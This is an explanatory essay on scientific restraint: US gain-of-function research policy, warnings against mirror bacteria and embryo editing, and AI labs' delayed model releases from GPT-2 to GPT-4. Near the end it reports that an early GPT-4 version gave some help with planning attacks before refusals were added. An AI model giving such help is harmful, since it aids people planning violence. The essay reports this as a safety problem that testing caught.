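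| Funding pause for work on influenza, SARS and MERS | White House and federal funders | Accidents at federal laboratories | October 2014 to December 2017 |
| Review of the riskiest proposals by the health department | Federal funders | The end of the funding pause | From December 2017, with unclear force after May 2025 |
| Wider review policy | Biden White House | An expert review prompted by COVID-19 | Never took effect, because Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it the day before it was due to start |
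| Suspension of projects, then a funding ban | Trump White House | The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 | From May 2025 |

### The bird flu experiments and the moratorium of 2012

In 2011 two teams wanted to know whether H5N1 bird flu could start to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Each team made a virus that could travel through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

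The NIH had helped to fund both projects. The public debate began late that year, when the papers had already been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the NSABB asked the journals to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They said they needed time to explain the benefits of the research and their precautions, and that governments needed time to discuss the research.

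In March, after reading revised versions, the NSABB withdrew its objection to publishing the papers, and both were in print by the end of June. The moratorium lasted about a year because governments were still working out their rules. The researchers ended it in January 2013, saying it had served its purpose in many countries. They asked US-funded laboratories to wait for the US government's new funding rules, which came out the following month.

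This caution required the laboratories to give up a year of work they wanted to do. But the viruses that had caused the alarm already existed, and nobody had shown during that year that they were less dangerous than people feared. The flu researchers could point only to a year of discussion and better rules, whereas the biologists who relaxed the recombinant DNA rules had experiments on how harm might happen. In August 2013 Fouchier, Kawaoka and several colleagues announced plans for similar experiments on H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had begun to infect people in China that spring.

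### Accidents at federal laboratories and the pause of 2014

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that one of its laboratories might have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. In July a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The CDC then admitted that another of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to a poultry laboratory, where the chickens died.

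Nobody fell ill, and none of these laboratories had been trying to make a pathogen more dangerous. The government still took the accidents as a warning about much riskier work, rather than as unrelated lapses to be fixed separately. The near-miss experiments suggest that people usually fail to see such accidents as warnings.

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in federal funding for new research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. It asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, later said that the pause had covered 21 projects and that the agency had exempted 10 of them.

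Critics think the pause was less complete than that. In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Britschgi (2025) says that the NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH has denied that this work met its definition of gain-of-function research.

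### How likely was an accident to start a pandemic?

Politicians and funders imposed the pause, but some scientists had asked for something like it. In July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, made up of researchers and public health experts, urged a halt to creating new potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks properly. The group said accidents with regulated pathogens were happening in American laboratories more than twice a week on average.

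The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, one of its founders, published an estimate of the risk that year with Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert. American high-containment laboratories had about two accidental infections for every 1,000 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year). Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at 5% to 60%. Multiplying these figures gives each laboratory a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and roughly 1 in 1,000 of causing a pandemic in a given year. For ten laboratories doing such work for ten years, the total risk would be about 1% to 10%. Such a pandemic could kill tens of millions of people or far more, so they calculated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

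Fouchier replied that his laboratory was much safer than the average laboratory on which those figures were based. His staff were vaccinated, had access to antiviral drugs and worked with many layers of protection. He calculated that his research would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Other virologists pointed out that a virus adapted to ferrets might not spread well among people.

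Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is wide and rests on a guess about how easily the virus would spread, so it could be far too high. Fouchier's figure is harder to believe because it assumes that the precautions work as designed and that nobody does anything the calculation left out. The CDC staff who sent H5N1 to the poultry laboratory thought they were handling a mild virus, so precautions meant for a dangerous one would not have helped. Ord's objection to the wartime calculation about igniting the atmosphere also applies here, since the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is much larger than the calculated chance.

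The benefits are just as hard to measure. Supporters argued that the experiments would show which changes in wild viruses to watch for and help governments prepare vaccines. GAO's auditors found that the research had taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but that experts disagreed on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. Experts broadly agreed that the research carried risks.

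Simon Wain-Hobson, himself a virologist, is harsher in *Sun goes down on dangerous Gain of Folly research*, arguing that the bird flu studies did nothing to prepare the United States for the H5N1 outbreak in its dairy cows. He also quotes two later papers in which scientists who had supported the experiments in 2012 concluded that ordinary infections were unlikely to produce a bird flu that could spread between people.

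The experts understood the hazard but disagreed about whether the research should continue. Those who ran the experiments generally wanted to carry on, while many of their opponents worked in neighbouring fields such as epidemiology. Scientists on the Manhattan Project were similarly divided, with more dissent in Chicago than at Los Alamos. People close to the work know the precautions better, but they also have more to lose if it stops.

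### The review system that followed

The NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017. By then it had commissioned an independent study of the risks and benefits, and the NSABB had concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function work needed extra oversight. This work helped officials sort the research by how worrying it was, but did not show that the most worrying kind was safe, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could have shown that.

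Under the new system, an agency such as the NIH had to refer a proposal to a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) if it expected the work to create or use an enhanced version of a potential pandemic pathogen. The panel weighed the risks against the benefits and judged whether the researchers could do the work safely. It reviewed three projects in its first few years. In 2018 it approved further bird flu work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. Britschgi writes that the panel reviewed only "a handful" of experiments and let almost all proceed unchanged.

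A short list could mean that few laboratories wanted to do such work, or that funders rarely referred it to the panel. The agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether the panel would see it, so the agency had a reason to read the definition narrowly. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS define its terms more clearly and tell the public more about who reviewed proposals and how. HHS had done neither by December 2025, so outsiders still could not tell which explanation was right.

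In May 2024 the Biden administration published a replacement policy that combined the rules for enhanced pandemic pathogens with those for "dual-use research of concern", meaning research that others could misuse to cause harm. According to *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025), it also barred federal money for such work in seven places, including China, Russia and Iran. Critics complained that there was still no independent regulator. Universities spent a year preparing for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025.

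### The order of May 2025 and the policy of July 2026

On 5 May 2025, one day before that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Meanwhile, agencies were to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States and stop paying for it in countries of concern such as China.

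The NIH refused new applications for such work within two days of the order, and in June it announced that it would suspend existing projects. The order was intended to tighten the rules, but it left unclear whether the older policies still governed research that the 2024 policy would have covered, as the Congressional Research Service noted in July.

The first suspensions, in July 2025, mostly affected research that few people had worried about. Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 for work on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Britschgi reports that the list included almost no virology. He quotes Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long opposed gain-of-function research, who said the NIH's virology staff "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting their own projects.

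A statement from the NIH's leadership, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, supports part of Ebright's complaint. According to the statement, staff at the agency's infectious disease institute listed the projects that might fall under the order, then shortened the list on their own judgement. Their superiors told them to submit the full list. In a letter to the White House, the NIH named a further 172 awards that it might suspend. The staff may have been protecting dangerous work or sparing harmless projects from a clumsy order. Either way, the people who fund a field can weaken restrictions that politicians impose on it.

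The new policy was due by 2 September 2025 but did not appear by then. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised the NIH on drafts until it let him go that August, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for the delay. He said the disputes he saw were about how much to tell the public and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) finally came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Earlier policies had mostly relied on reviewing risky proposals. The new one bans federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society:

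- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

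If a project might lead to one of these outcomes, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. This removes much of the old system's conflict of interest, because funders must send the body every proposal that researchers have flagged, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers said there was nothing to flag. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban purely computational research, even when it involves designing new agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

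The policy does not cover most privately funded research. It says that stopping all dangerous work would require a new law, and it leaves that question to a working group.

The policy gave agencies until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. Research institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own committees. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, flagged projects will stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. There was no public sign of either by early December, though that does not prove that the agencies missed both deadlines. The order's companion rule on screening purchases of synthetic DNA was due in August 2025, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a year later that it had still not appeared. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers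 federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that covers only researchers with federal grants.

### The cost to ordinary research

Virologists have objected to the definitions at least as much as to the restrictions. For example, a laboratory that adapts a human virus to infect mice, in order to test a drug, has changed the virus's host range. The new policy should allow this if no serious harm to society could follow, but the researcher has to judge that in advance and sign a statement saying so. A wrong guess could mean years without funding, so a researcher may decide to study something else.

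Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the definition in the 2025 order in effect banned all virology. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, warned that officials could read it as covering routine work such as growing viruses in cells. Wain-Hobson, who quotes them both, calls such fears nonsense. He points out that the order describes the research it targets in virologists' technical language, and that six of its seven outcomes closely match a list in an American report from 2004. He had worried that lawmakers would write too broad a rule, but thought this one avoided that mistake.

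The tuberculosis suspensions suggest that the virologists more accurately predicted how officials would apply the order. The ASM, which represents American microbiologists, wrote in July 2025 that the suspensions were hampering work on treatments and diagnostics that was already under close scrutiny. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. He had also warned that strict American rules would push researchers towards countries with weaker ones. That would reduce the benefit of a ban, although a laboratory that depends on NIH grants can't easily move.

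Some supporters of tight controls also have doubts about the new policy. Lipsitch, who spent a decade arguing for stricter oversight, says in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, that it could turn out too loose or too strict, depending on how officials carry it out. According to the same report, 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. After more than a year, the suspensions had clearly hurt these researchers but had probably reduced pandemic risk only a little.

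### What the COVID-19 dispute changed

The COVID-19 pandemic made laboratory accidents a national political issue. Zimmer and Anthes (2025) report in *The New York Times* that Trump linked his order to the claim that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Several published studies point instead to animals sold at a market in the city. American intelligence agencies disagree. The FBI favours a laboratory origin, as do the CIA and the Department of Energy, both with low confidence. According to a 2021 assessment, the National Intelligence Council and four other agencies favoured a natural origin.

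The dispute does not appear to have changed laboratory practice directly, since new restraints did not follow soon after it began. The 2017 review system stayed in place for more than five years after the first cases. The expert panel that reviewed it proposed sweeping changes, which went into the 2024 policy, but that policy never took effect. The eventual suspensions largely left out the viruses in dispute. The politics changed much faster. Members of Congress introduced bills to ban the research or have it independently reviewed, and two prominent critics of it, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Jay Bhattacharya, took charge of HHS and the NIH. Bhattacharya called the 2026 policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

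The pandemic could still have changed what virologists choose to do without leaving a public record. Wain-Hobson says that Fouchier and Kawaoka have "moved on" from the arguments they made in 2012, but he attributes this to later findings about how rarely such viruses emerge and does not mention any new fear of accidents. The dispute over whether an accident started the pandemic may even have made virologists less willing to discuss the danger openly, because admitting that an accident could start one now sounds like taking a side.

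A draft biosafety policy that the NIH published in August 2026 may change daily laboratory work more directly. It would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that the NIH first issued after Asilomar. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend those rules to all biohazards, genetically modified or not, and to loosen them for low-risk research. Incidents like the forgotten smallpox and mishandled anthrax of 2014 would then fall under the same policy as work with engineered viruses.

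## Do scientists ever hold back while a danger is still years away?

Unlike the flu researchers, scientists in two other fields called for restraint before anyone had done what they feared. Synthetic biologists warned in 2024 against creating mirror bacteria, and nobody is known to be trying to make them. Geneticists warned in 2015 against making babies from edited embryos, but a researcher in China did so three years later.

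### Giving up on mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms use right-handed DNA and build their proteins from left-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both, along with everything else in it. It could in principle live much as an ordinary bacterium does, but immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it. The viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might not recognise it either.

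Chemists at Purdue University pointed out this danger in 1992, but few biologists took it seriously because the technology seemed remote. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a workshop in February 2019 at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists suggested bold projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, including mirror bacteria. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was there, recalled that everybody thought the idea was cool and that nobody in the room specialised in immunology or infectious disease. The foundation gave $4 million that year to a group that hoped to build mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026).

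The doubts came from outside the field. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation studying catastrophic biological risks, began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to work on biosecurity. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries about mirror life to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one. The group later brought in Glass and Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. They tried to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten all life, but became convinced that the danger was real.

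In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They judged that the capability was probably at least a decade away and would need large investments. Most of them had been sceptical of the danger at first. The group included two Nobel laureates and Thomas Inglesby, who ten years earlier had helped to estimate the risk of a laboratory-made flu pandemic.

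They did not think containment would solve the problem, because laboratories have accidents and other people could remove the safeguards from an organism once it existed. They wanted governments to forbid research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and to prevent anyone from making certain key components, such as a complete mirror genome. But they asked for no new limits on most work with individual mirror molecules, which drug developers value because the body breaks them down slowly.

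Some of the signatories were giving up their own plans. Adamala and Glass wrote in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they had begun working towards a mirror cell in about 2018 and had looked forward to its success. Giving up this long-term goal did not end their careers, since both continued to work on ordinary synthetic cells.

### What funders and official bodies decided

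In February 2025, fifty years after the original Asilomar conference, a meeting there produced an appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed the appeal, according to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*. Meetings followed in Paris and Manchester, and organisers planned another in Singapore for autumn 2026. Two of the original signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, also found in July 2026 that no group was known to be working on it.

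Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, said they would not pay for research leading to mirror organisms. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", according to the United Nations University's summary of their brief.

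A US National Academies study of synthetic cells recommended a national strategy for governing biotechnology and better evidence on the risks and benefits of different kinds of cell, according to MSUToday (2026). The US funding ban of July 2026 went further and covers dangerous mirror organisms.

By late 2026 there was broad agreement and some funding was unavailable, but there were no binding international rules. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared even a narrow moratorium on work that would lead directly to mirror life. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND in November 2026 (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), still put the technology 10 to 30 years away and described the policy discussion as emerging.

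### Objections to the warning

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, thinks the signatories exaggerate the danger. In *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would compete poorly with natural ones. He compared the warning to banning the transistor out of fear of cybercrime 30 years later, and worried that regulators would stifle useful research. Other critics note that some cell-surface sugars already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and that immune systems can recognise both.

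Researchers can test parts of this disagreement without making anything dangerous. Fady's organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, ran simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. It has also proposed laboratory studies of whether the immune system would detect them, which Fady considers the next thing to check. If the results are reassuring, scientists could relax with good reason, as biologists did after testing weakened bacteria in the 1970s.

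Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, gave the most detailed reply. In a *Nature* article, Zhu (2025) argued that mirror organisms are so far beyond present science that limits on basic research would be premature. His group had needed nearly four years to make a single mirror-image protein fragment, and a living cell needs hundreds to thousands of different components. He feared that restrictions would hold back drugs for cancer and infections, and compared such restrictions to banning gene cloning long before it produced insulin.

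That comparison does not help him much. Molecular biologists stopped some cloning experiments in 1974, but bacteria were making human insulin four years later. His objection is stronger against open-ended limits on mirror molecules than against a ban on building the organism. Most of the warning's signers would agree with him about the molecules.

The main dispute is over the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the machines that cells use to make proteins, and a mirror version could produce mirror-image drugs much faster than chemists can. It would also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror cell. Adamala would stop short of building one. Zhu has been trying to build a simplified version since 2016 and believes it would still be far from a living organism. He has an obvious stake in the answer, but so did Adamala and Glass before they changed their minds.

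Zhu suggested instead that governments wait to write rules until somebody assembled an ordinary cell that could reproduce itself, because they would still have time before anyone could make a mirror version. This resembles an if-then commitment, and it has the advantage that governments would have better information when they wrote the rules.

The field came closer to that checkpoint within a year. In July 2026 Adamala's team announced a synthetic cell that grew, copied its DNA and divided. The cell cannot make its own ribosomes and dies without constant supplies, according to Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*. It therefore probably does not meet Zhu's condition, but there is no agreement on who would declare the checkpoint reached or what governments would then have to do. The announcement also shows how narrow the restraint is. Adamala has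 given up building a mirror cell but is still advancing one of the technologies that someone else could use to build it. The warning said researchers should continue this kind of work.

### The consensus on embryo editing

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way the resulting child can pass on to its own children. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made this much easier after 2012. In March 2015, amid rumours that someone had already edited human embryos, Edward Lanphier, Fyodor Urnov and colleagues asked scientists in *Nature* not to modify the DNA of human reproductive cells. A week later another group, which included David Baltimore and Paul Berg from the 1974 moratorium, published a narrower appeal in *Science*. They wanted laboratory research to continue but strongly discouraged anyone from making a gene-edited baby.

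The rumours proved true that April, when a team in Guangzhou reported editing embryos that could not have developed into babies. The team made the intended repair in only a few of them and also found unwanted changes elsewhere in the DNA.

In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that making a baby from an edited embryo would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and there was broad social agreement about the proposed use. Scientists widely shared this view, but the statement was not binding.

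Official advice then became more permissive. In 2017 a US National Academies committee said clinical trials of heritable editing might eventually be acceptable for serious inherited diseases, under strict conditions. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded in July 2018 that it could be ethical in some circumstances. Editing had become more accurate, which justified some of this change, but nobody had shown that it was safe enough to use in making a child.

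### He Jiankui and what followed

In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to protect the girls from HIV by disabling a gene that the virus commonly uses. Their father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and one twin kept a working copy of the gene. A third child from the project was born the following year.

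He knew about the consensus. He had discussed embryo editing with leading American scientists, and several learned of his plans in advance. Some told him not to go ahead, but none alerted the public. His team had also told an ethics committee that it hoped to stand out in an increasingly competitive field. Because he wanted to be first, he could feel race pressure even without a rival close behind him.

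Other scientists, including more than a hundred in China, condemned him almost at once. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China's existing rules had forbidden what he did but carried no serious penalty. In 2021 the country made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

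Scientists' response was less clear. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit called He's work irresponsible, but also said it was time to define a responsible route to clinical trials. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, called in *Nature* for countries to ban the clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. No worldwide moratorium followed. The organisers of the third summit, held in London in 2023, concluded that heritable editing was still unacceptable.

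In the six years after He's announcement, no other scientist publicly reported a pregnancy from an edited embryo. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to try, but Russia's health ministry called it premature. He's prison sentence probably discouraged imitators more than another statement would have. They may also have been discouraged by reports from several teams in 2020 that CRISPR could delete large pieces of DNA, or even whole chromosomes, in human embryos.

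In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Within six months, two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics (originally called the Manhattan Project), had publicly announced plans to develop embryo editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million in private funding and said it would first study whether editing could be made safe.

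The organisations that called for the moratorium work mainly on treatments whose effects patients do not pass on to their children, so they would lose little by waiting. They could also suffer if a scandal over embryos turned the public against gene editing in general. The companies that would have to give something up did not call for the moratorium.

### Why stopping early was easier for mirror life

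Scientists had little to lose by giving up mirror bacteria. Adamala and Glass wrote that very few laboratories wanted to make them, and the signatories saw other ways to get most of the benefits. No company was selling anything that depended on a mirror organism, and no rival was close to making one. Making one would also take many years and large grants, so funders could hinder the work by refusing to pay for it. He Jiankui needed only a small team, an existing tool and some couples who wanted children, so public funders could not stop him by disapproving.

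The type of harm probably mattered too. In the race model, developers cut safety because they value winning, but a scientist who released a mirror bacterium might expect to die with everyone else. He Jiankui, however, could imagine that his gene-editing experiment would help the children, make him famous and advance his country's science.

These conditions may not last. Glass told Zadeh that he could imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life and keep it contained. By then the company might have spent years on the mirror ribosome and other profitable steps, and its scientists would have reason to see the final step as small. So far, no one close to finishing has stopped because of the 2024 warning or funders' promises.

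Many laboratories could have tried to create gene-edited babies, as He Jiankui did, and chose not to, so the consensus against it influenced most of the field but could not bind everyone. His breach directly affected three children and their families. If the mirror-life warning is right, one laboratory could do irreversible damage to much of the living world, so a consensus that nearly everyone follows would not be enough.

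## Did AI labs hold models back for longer as models grew more capable, 2018 to 2025?

Like the biologists who gave up work on mirror bacteria, AI companies first promised restraint when they had little to lose by it. Some later withheld working models from the public for months or years. Release dates are mostly public, so outsiders can check what the companies did as their models improved, but it is harder to establish why they did it.

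### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

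This if-then commitment was demanding, because keeping it would have required OpenAI to stop competing. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival deserved help. It also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, which gave it a reason to compete hard until the condition was met.

OpenAI repeated the promise in 2023, in a post about planning for AGI. There is no public record of the company acting on it, and according to Euronews (2026), OpenAI left it out of the new principles it published in April 2026. That month Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that drives people to do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology so widely that nobody held the ring. By that reasoning, helping a single project reach AGI first would be a mistake however careful the project was. Altman may sincerely believe this, but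 the promise required nothing of OpenAI while AGI looked distant, and the company dropped it when rivals were much closer to meeting the condition than in 2018.

### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to predict the next word of a text). It could write several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would hold back the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam.

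OpenAI released a small version that day, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A version with 355 million followed in May, and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported.

OpenAI delayed the release partly to practice for higher-stakes research. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that anyone who built AGI would need many past examples of how to handle such research, and that OpenAI was creating some. Critics suspected a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had copied the staged release, praised the intention but questioned "all the fanfare".

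By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone.

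OpenAI had some evidence for relaxing its restrictions on GPT-2, but withholding the model any longer would also have prevented little misuse, because other developers had released larger models since August.

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3, a much more capable model. From June 2020, it let developers use its models through an API, which ran them on OpenAI's computers without giving anyone a copy. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) said it chose the API to earn money for research and to be able to respond to misuse. After the API launched, OpenAI worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The companies could not have done this if the hackers had run their own copies.

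This restriction lasted much longer than the one on GPT-2, probably because it also suited the business. Similarly, Genentech's safer method, using an artificial insulin gene, also helped it beat its competitors. Controlled access made misuse easier to stop, but it is weak evidence of how much income OpenAI would have given up for safety.

### The chatbots that Google and Anthropic kept private

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but did not release it. Three people familiar with the decision said the company had judged it too risky, according to an April 2023 New York Times report carried by Communications Today, *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. In an interview in late 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google research leader, said it would not be responsible for Google to let people mass-produce AI-generated content without controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT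 four weeks later (Fortune, 2023).

According to Gizmodo, Google's leaders gave staff a different reason that December. They said a chatbot's mistakes could damage Google's reputation, while smaller start-ups had little to lose. Google also earned most of its money from search advertising, which a good chatbot might threaten. And it had held back criticism as well as products, stopping some of its own researchers from publishing papers about the risks of large language models. Safety probably explains part of the delay, but nobody outside Google can say how much.

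The motive is clearer at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, later said he had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He was more worried about how competitors would react than about what Claude itself might do.

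Amodei called the decision to hold back Claude "very commercially expensive" in a 2026 podcast quoted by NDTV, and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. Both estimates assume that Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT, and a company of about 50 people might have struggled to serve so many users. Even so, this is the best example of costly caution at an AI company before 2023.

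Anthropic held Claude back from release until March 2023. By then ChatGPT had started the race that the delay was meant to prevent, though nobody had found that chatbots were safer than Amodei had feared. Amodei thought the world had "probably" gained a few months from the delay. A year later, Claude 3 was, by some measures, the most capable model available to the public.

### What ChatGPT changed

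OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Grant and Metz reported that Google's management declared a "code red". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms, and Meta employees circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products.

A Google presentation seen by The New York Times proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept when releasing AI. Altman replied on Twitter that this obviously meant "increase", and that OpenAI would "continually decrease the level of risk we are comfortable taking" as its models became more powerful. His reply is one of the industry's most direct statements that caution will grow with capability.

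Google released its chatbot Bard to some users on 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Two of the company's reviewers had recommended blocking the launch. Their manager, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks, according to two people familiar with the matter. Gennai said that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had added some risks to the document. Google said it had limited Bard's release because of these debates.

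Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had moved faster and launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, on 7 February. Within days, a two-hour conversation with the chatbot left the journalist Kevin Roose "deeply unsettled" (Mollman 2023). Microsoft had quickly withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, when users provoked it into racist remarks, but it kept Bing's chatbot running. More than a million people had access within two weeks.

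Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, sometimes with a lead of only weeks. In March Microsoft laid off the remaining members of one of its AI ethics teams, though it said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics.

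The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts this behaviour, since in it a leader cuts safety when a rival catches up. The model fits Google especially well. The company had kept its chatbots private for more than two years, and then its competition changed in the winter of 2022. Google's own reviewers still thought Bard was not ready, although the company could fairly say that millions of people had used ChatGPT without a catastrophe.

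### From months of testing to days

OpenAI waited longer to release its next model, GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and came out on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* says OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because it feared that racing between labs would lower safety standards. More than 50 outside experts tested the model for dangerous behaviour. An early version gave some help with planning attacks, but the launch version refused many such requests.

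OpenAI also asked skilled forecasters how the launch might affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race down, but OpenAI went ahead. Fortune (2023) describes the six months OpenAI had already taken as fine-tuning for both safety and ease of use, so some of that time went into making GPT-4 a better product. Microsoft revealed on launch day that Bing's chatbot had been running on GPT-4, so the public had already been using a version of it for five weeks.

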